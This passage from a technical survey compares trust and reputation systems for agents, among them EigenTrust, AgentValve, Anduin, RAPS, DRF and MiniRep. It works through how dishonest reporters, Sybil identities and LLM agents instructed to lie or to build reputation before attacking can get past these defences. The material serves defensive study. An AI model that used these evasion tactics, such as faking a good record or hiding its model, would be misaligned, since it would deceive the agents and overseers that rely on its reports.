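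Škorić and colleagues object that the rule multiplies opinions when it should multiply evidence. One result is that the same evidence counts for more if it arrives in separate reports. If A sent ten reports of one dealing each, Q would count them as 5.7 dealings, compared with 2.5 for a single report of all ten. Škorić and colleagues propose multiplying the reported counts by a factor that depends on trust in the reporter. Hang, Wang and Singh (2008), in *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks*, use the belief *b*₁ as this factor, so A's evidence counts as 6.7 dealings however many reports A splits it into.

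However, multiplying counts removes a useful limit. Under the standard rule, a single report from A can never count for more than 4 dealings, even if A claims ten thousand. With multiplied counts, the same report would count for about 6,700 dealings. A designer who adopts the newer rule needs another limit on exaggeration, such as the one in TRAVOS.

### Why hearsay counts twice

Discounting, like pooling, assumes that reports are independent. If agents pass on what they have heard as though they had seen it, Q can receive totals that count the same dealings more than once. Suppose A tells B about its 8 successes and 2 failures with S, and B, which has never dealt with S, adds them to its own total. B then reports that total to A, which adds it to its own and now has 16 successes and 4 failures. After one more message each way, A has 40 successes and 10 failures, all from the same ten dealings.

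Yu and Singh's agents avoid this because they use hearsay only for their own decisions and never pass it on.

First-hand reports can still count twice if Q reaches one witness by several paths. In an example from Hang and colleagues, one witness has had 50 good and 5 bad experiences with the target, and another has had 20 good and none bad. Q reaches the first witness by three paths, with beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Adding the paths doubles that witness's evidence and brings the total to 118 good and 10 bad experiences, although the two witnesses had only 70 and 5. Hang and colleagues instead keep only the most trusted path to each witness, which gives 58 and 4.

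Paths to different witnesses may also share a link. If A introduced Q to both witnesses, a mistake about A affects both reports. In *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, Jøsang and Bhuiyan describe an earlier method that removes the most uncertain paths until the rest no longer overlap, which can lose information. Their own method splits shared links instead.

*NostrAgent* (2026), an identity and delegation system for AI agents, treats all paths as independent. Agents sign statements of how confident they are in each other's abilities. The strength of a path is the product of the confidences along it, halved for every link, and paths can have up to four links. If the path strengths are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the combined trust is

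1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…

Suppose Q trusts A at 0.9 and A trusts a dishonest agent D at 0.9. D vouches fully for one of its own identities, which vouches fully for a bad target. That path has a strength of 0.05. If D does this with 100 identities, the combined trust is 0.99, although every path depends on A's mistaken trust in D. *NostrAgent* relies on a charge for each identity to deter such attacks. It also allows only positive statements, so C couldn't use it to attack S, but an honest agent couldn't use it to warn Q either.

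### EigenTrust

EigenTrust extends the chains to the whole network and gives each peer one score that everyone uses. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers offered fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003).

Peer *i* subtracts its bad downloads from peer *j* from its good ones to get *s*_*ij*, and counts a negative result as 0. It then divides by the total for all peers:

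*c*_*ij* = max(*s*_*ij*, 0) / Σ_*j* max(*s*_*ij*, 0)

Each peer therefore has one unit of trust to divide among the others and can't gain influence by entering huge numbers. The algorithm weights each peer's opinions by that peer's own score and repeats the calculation until the scores settle:

new *t*_*j* = (1 − *a*) Σ_*i* *c*_*ij* *t*_*i* + *a* *p*_*j*

Here *t*_*j* is peer *j*'s score, and *p*_*j* is its share of the starting trust. A few *pre-trusted* peers, such as the network's founders, share all the starting trust, so *p*_*j* is 0 for everyone else. The constant *a* sets how much trust returns to the pre-trusted peers in each round. Without this return, a group of malicious peers that trust only each other would keep all the trust that reached them. The protection fails if a pre-trusted peer joins such a group.

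Suppose the network consists of Q, C and S, where Q is pre-trusted and *a* is 0.2. Q's good downloads outnumber its bad ones by 6 from C and by 2 from S, so Q gives 0.75 of its trust to C and 0.25 to S. S divides its trust equally between Q and C. C has had equally good service from Q and S, so an honest C would also give each of them half. If C falsely reports that S never sent it a good file, all of C's trust goes to Q.

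| C's report | Score of Q | Score of C | Score of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| False | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

C's lie halves S's score and slightly raises C's own. C keeps its influence because it sends good files, and the formula doesn't compare C's opinion of S with what Q gets from S. If Q kept a track record of C's reports, Q's good downloads from S would count against C.

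Kamvar and colleagues explicitly assume that a peer that supplies genuine files will probably rate other peers truthfully too. Their system worked well against simple attackers. In a simulation where 40 per cent of peers were malicious and vouched for each other, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake without the system and about 10 per cent with it. Mistakes by good peers caused some of the remaining fake downloads.

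"The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks" also tests "malicious spies", which send only good files but give all their trust to peers that send fakes. With about 500 good uploads, this strategy led to about 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 when malicious peers sent a mix of good and fake files themselves. The spies' scores didn't fall over time because they never sent a fake. A track record of their recommendations would have exposed them as soon as other peers tried the recommended sources.

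*TrustFlow* (2026) adapts this kind of calculation to AI agents by giving each agent a separate reputation for each topic, so a reputation for translation does not carry over to programming. It also treats a paid task as a sign that the buyer trusts the seller, but a payment shows confidence in the seller's work, not in its opinions of other agents.

### Limiting the trust that each link can carry

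Another approach limits the amount at risk on each link. If Q and A are the only honest agents that trust C, and each will risk at most $10 on it, then C and its accomplices together can put at most $20 at risk. C can create thousands of identities that trust each other without limit, but any payment to them from an honest agent must still cross the link from Q or the link from A.

AgentValve applies this principle to payments between AI agents. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, describe a program on a blockchain that approves a payment only if the links between buyer and seller have enough unused capacity. Suppose Q wants to pay S $5 and the only route runs through A:

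1. The program transfers the money and reserves $5 of capacity on the link from Q to A and on the link from A to S.
2. If Q is satisfied, the program releases both reservations and creates a direct link from Q to S worth $5.
3. If Q is dissatisfied, both links permanently lose $5 of capacity.
4. If Q is neutral or doesn't respond in time, the program releases the reservations and changes nothing else.

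A bad outcome therefore reduces the capacity of the links that made the payment possible, and in this respect AgentValve resembles a track record. But AgentValve reduces every link on the route equally, whether the cause was a false recommendation or bad luck. It also doesn't estimate how likely S is to succeed.

The first links come from trusted agents called TrustRoots. A new seller can buy capacity from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity, so the seller gains nothing by dividing the money among many identities. The Influence Limiter also caps the harm that a group of identities can do, but its reporters earn influence by reporting accurately.

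In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed at the fixed limit. Under two comparison policies that added up positive feedback, the amount grew in proportion to the number of identities. The limit follows from the mathematics, and the tests confirm that the program enforces it.

C can still attack S by buying from it and complaining, but C must first earn capacity by paying honest agents, and each complaint uses some of that capacity. If routes can have up to *H* links, C can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents for each dollar it pays them. Zhang and colleagues constructed a 16-link route on which the damage reached this maximum of 15 dollars. In a network built from Ethereum transactions, the average damage never exceeded 3.6 dollars per dollar paid.

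The limits also block legitimate payments. The Ethereum network had 1,055 agents and only 1,628 links. Even with up to eight paths of up to ten links each, AgentValve approved half of the test payments, and 44 per cent of all test payments were impossible by any route. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six links each, two paths of up to eight links were enough to approve 99 per cent. The method works best in a market that already has many trusting relationships.

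The guarantee covers the money at risk at one moment, not total losses over time. If Q doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the program restores the capacity and the seller can cheat again. A malicious buyer can also tie up links by repeatedly making payments and leaving them unresolved until the deadline.

### Using payments as evidence of trust

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses similar limits to rank sellers, but needs no reports. It starts with the sellers Q already pays, finds their other customers, and traces where else those customers spend money. The amounts paid limit how much trust can flow along each route. An attacker must therefore spend real money at sellers Q already uses, and its rating can't exceed what it spends there, however many identities it creates.

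The system was tested on records of 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, made through x402, a payment method for AI agents. Its best-protected version was about as accurate as a simple count of shared customers. For 813 buyers who later tried a new seller, it ranked the buyer's chosen seller first in 22.8 per cent of cases, compared with 23.2 per cent for the simple count. But putting a fake seller at the top of all 813 lists would cost $8,259 with the best-protected version, compared with $358 with the simple count.

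The test measures how well the system predicts demand, because a buyer's next choice doesn't prove that the service was good. The security proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's seller, so it doesn't cover a seller that serves customers well before starting to cheat.

The same data show why an agent might need something other than track records. Of 136,646 buyers active over 90 days, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days. Most would have had few chances to compare a reporter's statements with later outcomes. Ramji and colleagues' system can rank sellers for a buyer after a single purchase, but it cannot do so for a buyer with no history.

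### Evidence, reach and cost

The table compares what each approach requires and where an attacker would concentrate.

| Approach | Evidence needed | Strangers it can reach | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track records | Outcomes that followed a reporter's earlier reports to Q | Targets known to reporters that Q has tested | Many dealings, some of them bad | A reporter that builds up a good record before an important lie |
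| Discounted chains | Each agent's opinion of the next | Targets a few links away | A search for each question | One trusted intermediary, or evidence that arrives twice |
| EigenTrust | Downloads between peers, plus pre-trusted peers | Everyone with a rating from a trusted peer | Repeated exchanges across the network | Good suppliers that vouch for bad ones |
| AgentValve | Paid dealings with feedback, plus TrustRoots | Sellers with enough capacity on the way | A fee and reserved capacity for each payment | Fraud that buyers don't report in time |
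| Anduin | Public payment records | Sellers used by customers of Q's sellers | A calculation for each candidate | Money spent at sellers that Q uses |

EigenTrust needs little computation for the number of peers it covers. In a network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. AgentValve costs more per decision. Approving a payment over one direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, while eight separate paths of eight links would cost roughly $0.67 to $3.36 at the same prices. The median payment in the x402 data was one cent, so the check would make sense on Ethereum only for larger purchases.

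Q's choice also depends on how much it could lose. A track record can improve Q's estimate for S, but the next report may still be false. An agent making large payments therefore has reason to add a capacity limit, which doesn't improve the estimate but restricts the loss if it is wrong.

### Combining chains with track records

Referral chains and track records are easy to combine, because Q can find a reporter through a chain and then use its own outcomes to decide how much to believe that reporter. Yu and Singh's system works this way. Wang and colleagues treat a referral as a service like any other, so Q can score whoever provides it.

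A chain can also give an unknown reporter a starting weight. Suppose A says that 9 of B's reports to it were accurate and 1 was not. If Q multiplies these marks by its 0.67 belief in A, B starts with 6 good marks and 0.67 bad ones, which is a score of 0.81. If B then gives Q ten inaccurate reports in a row, its score falls only to 0.38, compared with 0.08 without A's recommendation. If Q had limited the recommendation to two marks in total, B would have started at 0.70 and fallen to 0.20. A small limit still gives a newcomer some initial weight, but lets Q's own experience outweigh A's recommendation more quickly.

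A's score for B is itself a second-hand report and may be dishonest. C could praise its accomplices as accurate reporters and call A a liar, and Q's record of C's reports on targets wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Even an honest score from A may mislead Q, because B may be reporting on targets that treat A and B alike but treat Q differently.

Škorić and colleagues offer a way to calculate trust from shared scores. Q calculates its trust in B as a reporter by adding its own evidence about B to everyone else's, after scaling each other agent's evidence by Q's trust in that agent. Q repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Unlike an EigenTrust score, the result differs for each asking agent. Because the calculation starts from Q's own evidence, an agent that Q can't connect to anyone it trusts has no effect on the result.

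But their formula uses the same trust in C to weight C's opinions of both targets and other reporters. C could therefore earn Q's trust by describing most targets accurately, then use that trust to discredit A. This repeats EigenTrust's mistake of letting skill at one task give weight to statements about another, except that here the two tasks are judging targets and judging reporters.

Q could also track how well C's scores for reporters match Q's own later findings, but this would take far more evidence. If judging one reporter takes 62 outcomes, as in the earlier example, checking C's scores for ten reporters could take 620, unless several of them report on the same jobs. It is more practical for Q to use shared scores only for reporters it hasn't yet tested, give those scores limited weight, and replace them with its own outcomes as these accumulate.

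## Tests with language-model agents

EscRepVote weights what one language-model agent reports about another. Most systems for such agents instead combine several agents' own answers to the same question, giving more weight to agents that did well before. If the worked example used such a system, A and C would each send Q a solution to the same maths problem instead of a report about S, and Q would have to choose between the solutions.

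Records build up faster this way, because each question tests every agent and Q doesn't have to risk a job to see an outcome. But live tasks have no answer key, so these systems usually rely on another language model to decide which answers were right, much as EscRepVote relies on its verifier.

### Credibility scores for teams with adversaries

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, designed a system for teams in which most members may be adversaries. Each agent's credibility score starts at 0.5, and the system updates it after every question:

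new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a misleading team answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution is the agent's share of responsibility for that answer, and η sets the speed of learning.

If the agents work alone, the system calculates each agent's contribution as a Shapley value. It adds the agent's answer to every possible group of the others' answers and takes a weighted average of the resulting changes in the team's reward. With five agents, there are 16 such groups for each agent. If the agents talk to each other, this calculation no longer works because removing one agent would change the others' answers. Instead, the language model GPT-4o mini acts as a judge, reading the conversation and dividing the responsibility among the agents.

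The paper's examples fit a slightly different formula, which first subtracts an equal share (0.20 for five agents) from each contribution. In one example, the team answered wrongly and the reward was −1. Two agents with contributions of 0 gained 2 per cent, two with 0.40 lost 2 per cent, and one with 0.20 kept its score. As in the Weighted-Score Update, only the difference from the average matters.

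That example also shows how a judge can misplace blame. The correct answer was B, but the team chose C. The agent that answered C throughout kept its score, while both agents that lost credibility had started with B. The judge was assessing influence on the team's answer rather than accuracy. A track record that compared each agent's own answer with the correct answer would have counted against the agent that answered C.

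In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to insert subtle errors without revealing that they were adversaries. The agents ran on small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They answered school and competition maths problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and open-ended research questions. A coordinating model wrote the team's answer, either with or without the credibility scores.

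Knowing the scores helped the coordinator in nearly every combination of model, task and communication pattern. The gains ranged from 5 to 51 percentage points, but one team of Mistral agents did 7 points worse. The gains were smaller when the agents worked alone and a formula chose the answer instead of a coordinating model. In that setup, credibility weights raised the share of fully correct answers on the maths tasks by 2 to 6 points compared with equal weights.

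Accuracy on the MMLU questions stayed within about two points of 31 per cent as the number of adversaries rose from one to four. This is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

Majority voting beat the credibility scores on school maths, even though most agents were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion. They attribute the scores' weaker result to the judge's mistakes about contributions. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model, the Qwen team's accuracy on these problems fell by 54 per cent.

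The judge also made mistakes on programming tasks, often accepting programs that didn't work even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. A single agent solved 32 per cent of the tasks before any discussion, while the credibility-weighted team solved at most 16 per cent afterwards. For tasks like these, a system could run the tests instead of relying on a judge.

### Agents that rate each other's answers

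A system by Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, is closer to second-hand reporting, because the agents rate one another's solutions. It weights each rating by the rater's reputation. If *w*_*ji* is the rating that agent *j* gives agent *i*, and *r*_*j* is agent *j*'s reputation, the combined score is

*w*_*i* = Σ_*j* *w*_*ji* × e^(*r*_*j*) / Σ_*k* e^(*r*_*k*)

Reputations lie between 0 and 1, so this weighting is mild. A rater with a perfect reputation counts only 2.7 times as much as one with a reputation of 0. If A had a reputation of 0.9 and C had 0.1, C's rating would still carry 31 per cent of the weight in a score based on their two ratings. An agent's reputation comes from the quality of its own solutions, so DRF, like EigenTrust, treats good work as evidence of good judgement.

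Reputations start at 0.5. If an agent's score *w* reaches a set threshold, its reputation *r* rises by 0.1 × *w*(1 − *r*). Otherwise it falls by 0.1 × *wr*. Under the formula for the fall as printed, an agent loses less reputation for worse work. At a reputation of 0.5, a failing score of 0.5 lowers reputation by 0.025, while a score of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005. Lou and colleagues intend the opposite, and replacing *w* with 1 − *w* in that formula could achieve it.

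DRF chooses agents for the next task by combining reputation and cost with a bonus for agents it has seldom used. The bonus gives agents with poor reputations further chances, so one unfair rating doesn't have to exclude an agent permanently.

In the tests, DRF chose three agents for each programming task and five for each logic puzzle, from groups of 6, 12 or 18. All the agents ran on the model DeepSeek-R1 and differed in ability only because of their instructions. About 30 per cent were told to perform badly, about 30 per cent to perform well, and the rest to give average answers. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. DyLAN also selects agents by having them rate each other, but it can't exclude weak ones from later rounds. Reflexion has agents revise their work after feedback.

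| System | Programming, 6 agents | Programming, 18 agents | Puzzles, 6 agents | Puzzles, 18 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 84.3 | 92.9 | 64.6 | 70.5 |
| DyLAN | 80.2 | 88.3 | 62.5 | 66.2 |
| Reflexion | 74.2 | 86.5 | 53.1 | 60.3 |

DRF was the most accurate in every case, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of weighting raters from the effect of choosing better agents. The published instructions for rating solutions don't mention low ability or lying, so the tests seem to have included bad workers but no dishonest raters.

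### Merging first-hand evidence with witness reports

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Q's situation. Its system, RAPS, treats language-model agents like devices that join and leave an ad-hoc network without central control. RAPS adapts Buchegger and Le Boudec's method of rating conduct and honesty separately.

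RAPS stores each rating as a beta distribution with a bad count *x* and a good count *y*, both starting at 1. The mean, *x*/(*x* + *y*), estimates the chance of misbehaviour. For every agent it deals with, Q keeps a first-hand rating, an overall rating and a rating as a witness. When S sends Q an answer, Q takes these steps:

1. Q's "watchdog", a language model, checks the answer and marks it 0 if it is useful or 1 if it contains an error or other misconduct.
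2. Q multiplies the old counts in its first-hand and overall ratings of S by a discount of 0.9, then adds the new mark to *x* or *y*.
3. Q may ask a few witnesses for their own first-hand ratings of S.
4. Q compares each report with its overall rating of S. The deviation is the difference between the two means, divided by √(variance of the report + variance of Q's rating). If the deviation reaches a threshold δ, the report fails and the witness gets a bad mark for honesty. Otherwise the witness gets a good mark.
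5. Q admits a report if it passes this test or if Q already trusts the witness. Q multiplies both counts in each admitted report by a factor ω, between 0 and 1, and adds them to its overall rating of S.

As printed, the rule for trusted witnesses accepts those whose honesty rating is above a threshold. A high rating here means the witness failed many tests, so the rule should accept those below the threshold.

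Suppose δ is 1.5, ω is 0.2 and Q forgets nothing. Q's single success and single failure with S give an overall rating of 2 bad and 2 good. A's report becomes 3 bad and 9 good, and C's becomes 11 bad and 1 good. A passes with a deviation of 0.98, and C fails with 1.76. Adding a fifth of A's counts gives Q 2.6 bad and 3.8 good, which raises the estimated chance that S will succeed from 0.50 to 0.59. If δ were 2, C would also pass and the estimate would fall to 0.45.

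Like Buchegger and Le Boudec's original, this test doesn't use later outcomes, so its power depends on how much Q already knows about S.

| Q's own dealings with S | Deviation of A's report | Deviation of C's report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.98 | 1.76 |
| 16 successes, 4 failures | 0.15 | 5.93 |

Q easily identifies C's lie after 20 dealings with the target, but by then it hardly needs the reports. If Q has had no dealings with the target, C's report passes at a δ of 1.5. No report about an unknown target can have a deviation above 1.73, so a δ of 2 would admit everything. C could then claim 10,000 failures and add 2,000 of them to Q's rating.

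C can also build up trust by agreeing with Q about targets Q already knows. Q will then accept C's lie about S even if the lie fails the test.

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 MMLU questions, with some agents answering truthfully and others instructed to lie. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the best result among seven other coordination methods.

| Truthful and lying agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Best other system |
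|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

With 153 questions, chance can move a score by about six points, so the first two rows are little evidence of an effect. The effect is clear once liars outnumber truthful agents. With three liars among five agents, however, the reputation system brought accuracy back up only to 83.0, the same score that a single truthful agent reasoning step by step achieved in this study.

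The column without reputation leaves out both the watchdog's direct checks and the witness reports, so it doesn't show how much the reports alone helped. The liars gave misleading answers to questions, but the study describes no witness that lied about its experience of another agent. The results support checking a peer's work directly but leave the defence against false reports largely untested.

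### Checking the current answer as well as the record

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question and may discuss and revise their answers before a program combines them. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that past performance is a poor guide to how much weight each agent should get. An agent may perform well until its reputation is high and then attack. Several agents may also agree on a wrong answer and support it with different arguments. The system may never receive evidence of which agents were right, because it gets only the combined answer, and a false consensus can look reasonable.

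In their example, the correct answer to a problem is the point (3, −1). Seven honest agents give this answer, and three attackers with excellent records give (3, 1). The attackers win a weighted vote if each has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest agent.

MiniRep therefore examines the current answers before combining them. A small language model, trained to recognise correct answers, estimates each answer's quality. The system combines this estimate with the level of agreement among the different models, and a second program looks for signs of manipulation. Leaving aside further penalties, an agent's weight is then

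weight from past tasks × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

If the attackers' answers have a quality of 0.2, the honest answers have 0.8, and the system detects no manipulation, each attacker's weight falls by a factor of six. An attacker would therefore need about 14 times an honest agent's weight from past tasks to win. If the system flags an answer of median quality as malicious, it cuts the weight of the agent that gave it by a factor of more than 100,000 and restricts that agent for the next three tasks.

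Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. They combined seven attacks with four mixtures of models and four choices of which agents to corrupt, making 112 attack conditions per benchmark. The agents did not discuss the tasks with each other, and every method received the same answers. The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, including majority voting, the Beta Reputation System and an adapted EigenTrust. The best method was chosen separately for each row and condition. All figures are percentages.

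| Task | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels, exact match | 21.5 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.4 | 34.4 | 34.9 | 33.9 |
| Competition maths | 59.3 | 66.8 | 54.4 | 62.0 |
| Programming | 79.5 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.2 |

MiniRep's clear advantage is in maths, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions, but it had most of this advantage even without an attack. When the attacks began, MiniRep lost 4.8 points, while the Beta Reputation System lost 0.9 from a lower starting point. The maths results are therefore stronger evidence for checking answers before using them than for the claim that relying on past performance fails under attack.

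In a harder test of relying on past performance, agents behave well for 30 tasks and then submit wrong answers. On programming tasks, with some of the strongest agents corrupted, this attack lowered TrueSkill's score from 77 to 51 per cent. TrueSkill is a rating system designed for games. The Beta Reputation System fell only from 79 to 75 per cent, and MiniRep scored 81 per cent.

The simpler methods probably held up because the quality-checking model gave them feedback after every task, so the attackers' records soon worsened. These methods also used only the seven highest-ranked agents, so an attacker lost all influence once it fell to eighth place. Q rarely gets feedback that quickly, and C needs only one lie about S to succeed.

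MiniRep's detector for malicious answers caught only about 35 per cent of those in maths and 10 per cent of those in programming. It also flagged some harmless answers, including about 9 per cent of those in maths. The system works mainly by reducing the weight of answers that look wrong, whoever sends them. Q could check a proposed maths answer in this way, but it can't tell from C's report alone whether S has failed ten jobs.

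### One score for different kinds of task

A language model can be excellent at one task and poor at another. Zhang and colleagues ranked the seven models behind their agents separately for each benchmark.

| Model | Emotion labels | Competition maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen-Flash | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| GLM | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen-Plus | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 7 | 5 |
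| Kimi | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| MiniMax | 7 | 2 | 7 |

The two best models at maths were the two worst at both other tasks. The rank correlation between emotion labelling and programming is 0.86, but between programming and maths it is −0.29. With only seven models, these correlations are rough. Still, an agent that chose the best programming model as its maths adviser would have got the fourth best of the seven at maths, which is no better than a random choice would do on average.

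An agent's reliability may also vary within one kind of task. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that it depends on the prompt, the context and the tools the agent uses, though they don't measure the effect. They conclude that reputation has to account for context, which reputation systems designed for people or simple devices often fail to do.

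Keeping a separate record for each kind of task solves part of the problem but requires more outcomes. If one record takes 62 outcomes, as in the earlier example, three take 186. TRAVOS would also divide each record into five bins. Q could start a new record from the reporter's results on similar tasks, but those results may be a poor guide. In the table, the rankings for programming and maths disagree, although the two look related.

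### Records that no longer describe the agent

An operator can replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions without changing its name, and the agent's track record then describes the earlier version. Li and colleagues turned truthful agents into liars by changing only their instructions, and Lou and colleagues used instructions to produce both good and bad workers from a single model. In both studies, the agents kept the same instructions throughout a run. None of the four studies describes a test in which an agent switches to another model partway through.

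The update rules give some idea of how RAPS would treat an agent that gives Q 30 good answers and then, after a change, only bad ones. RAPS stops sending work to an agent when the agent's estimated chance of misbehaviour reaches 0.7. Leaving witness reports aside, this would take 12 bad answers with the discount of 0.9 and 72 without discounting. A newcomer would reach 0.7 after two bad answers.

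MiniRep lowers its measure of an agent's recent quality faster than it raises it. The measure moves 30 per cent of the way towards a worse result but only 8 per cent of the way towards a better one. It covers half the distance to the new level in two tasks after a sudden decline but takes nine after an equally large improvement, so an agent with a better model gains influence slowly.

Q could instead store the model version with each outcome and reduce the old counts when the version changes. If Q kept a fifth of the 30 good marks, the agent would start with a score of 0.88, and six bad answers would lower it to 0.50. But this works only if Q learns of the change. A trusted agent would lose some influence if its operator announced an upgrade, so the operator would have a reason not to. Q also cannot directly see a change of instructions.

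### Reporters that make the same mistakes

Ten agents that run on the same model may all misread a question in the same way. If Q treats them as independent, it will be much too confident in their shared answer. For *n* equally accurate reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reports. This follows from the variance of an average, because the errors the reports have in common don't cancel.

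| Correlation between errors | 10 reports are worth | 100 reports are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.6, ninety extra reports add almost nothing. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents Q asks.

The correlation should be lower when agents report their own dealings with S than when they answer the same question. Chance affects each dealing separately, so its effects average out. But if the agents' model tends to accept faulty work, all the agents will overstate S's success rate.

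Separate track records can't reveal this problem, because ten copies of a good model all have good records. Q has to weight reporters jointly. Suppose nine reporters share a model and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, while a tenth is equally accurate but independent. Weights based on separate records would give the tenth reporter 10 per cent of the total. The weights that minimise the error of the average give it 39 per cent, because the other nine together carry only as much information as 1.55 independent reports.

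MiniRep has a rule of this kind. If *m* agents run on the same model, it limits their total weight to

weight of the strongest × (1 + 0.15 × (√*m* − 1))

Nine equal agents therefore count as 1.3, and an independent tenth would have 43 per cent of the weight before MiniRep chooses its final seven. These weights are close to the best ones for a correlation of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues chose the 0.15 without deriving it from measured correlations. The limit also keeps rising as the group grows, so a group of more than about 30 copies gets more weight than a correlation of 0.6 would justify.

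The rule depends on knowing which model each agent uses, which an attacker could conceal. It also treats different models as independent, so Qwen-Max, Qwen-Flash and Qwen-Plus count as three separate groups, although one company makes all three and they may well share some mistakes.

Q could estimate the correlations from outcomes by recording how often two reporters are wrong together. This doesn't require knowing their models, but with ten reporters Q would have to estimate correlations for 45 pairs. Even if both reporters in a pair have answered the same 62 questions, an estimated correlation of 0.6 could easily be off by 0.2.

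Shared mistakes can also distort the outcomes. In RAPS, the watchdogs run on the same model as the agents they check, and in DRF the same model writes and rates every solution. If that model rates a wrong answer as correct, the agent that gave it gets a good mark, and an agent that correctly disagreed may get a bad one. More outcomes of this kind would make Q more certain of the wrong weights. To avoid this, Q needs at least some outcomes that don't depend on the model's ratings, such as the result of running a program or completing a job.
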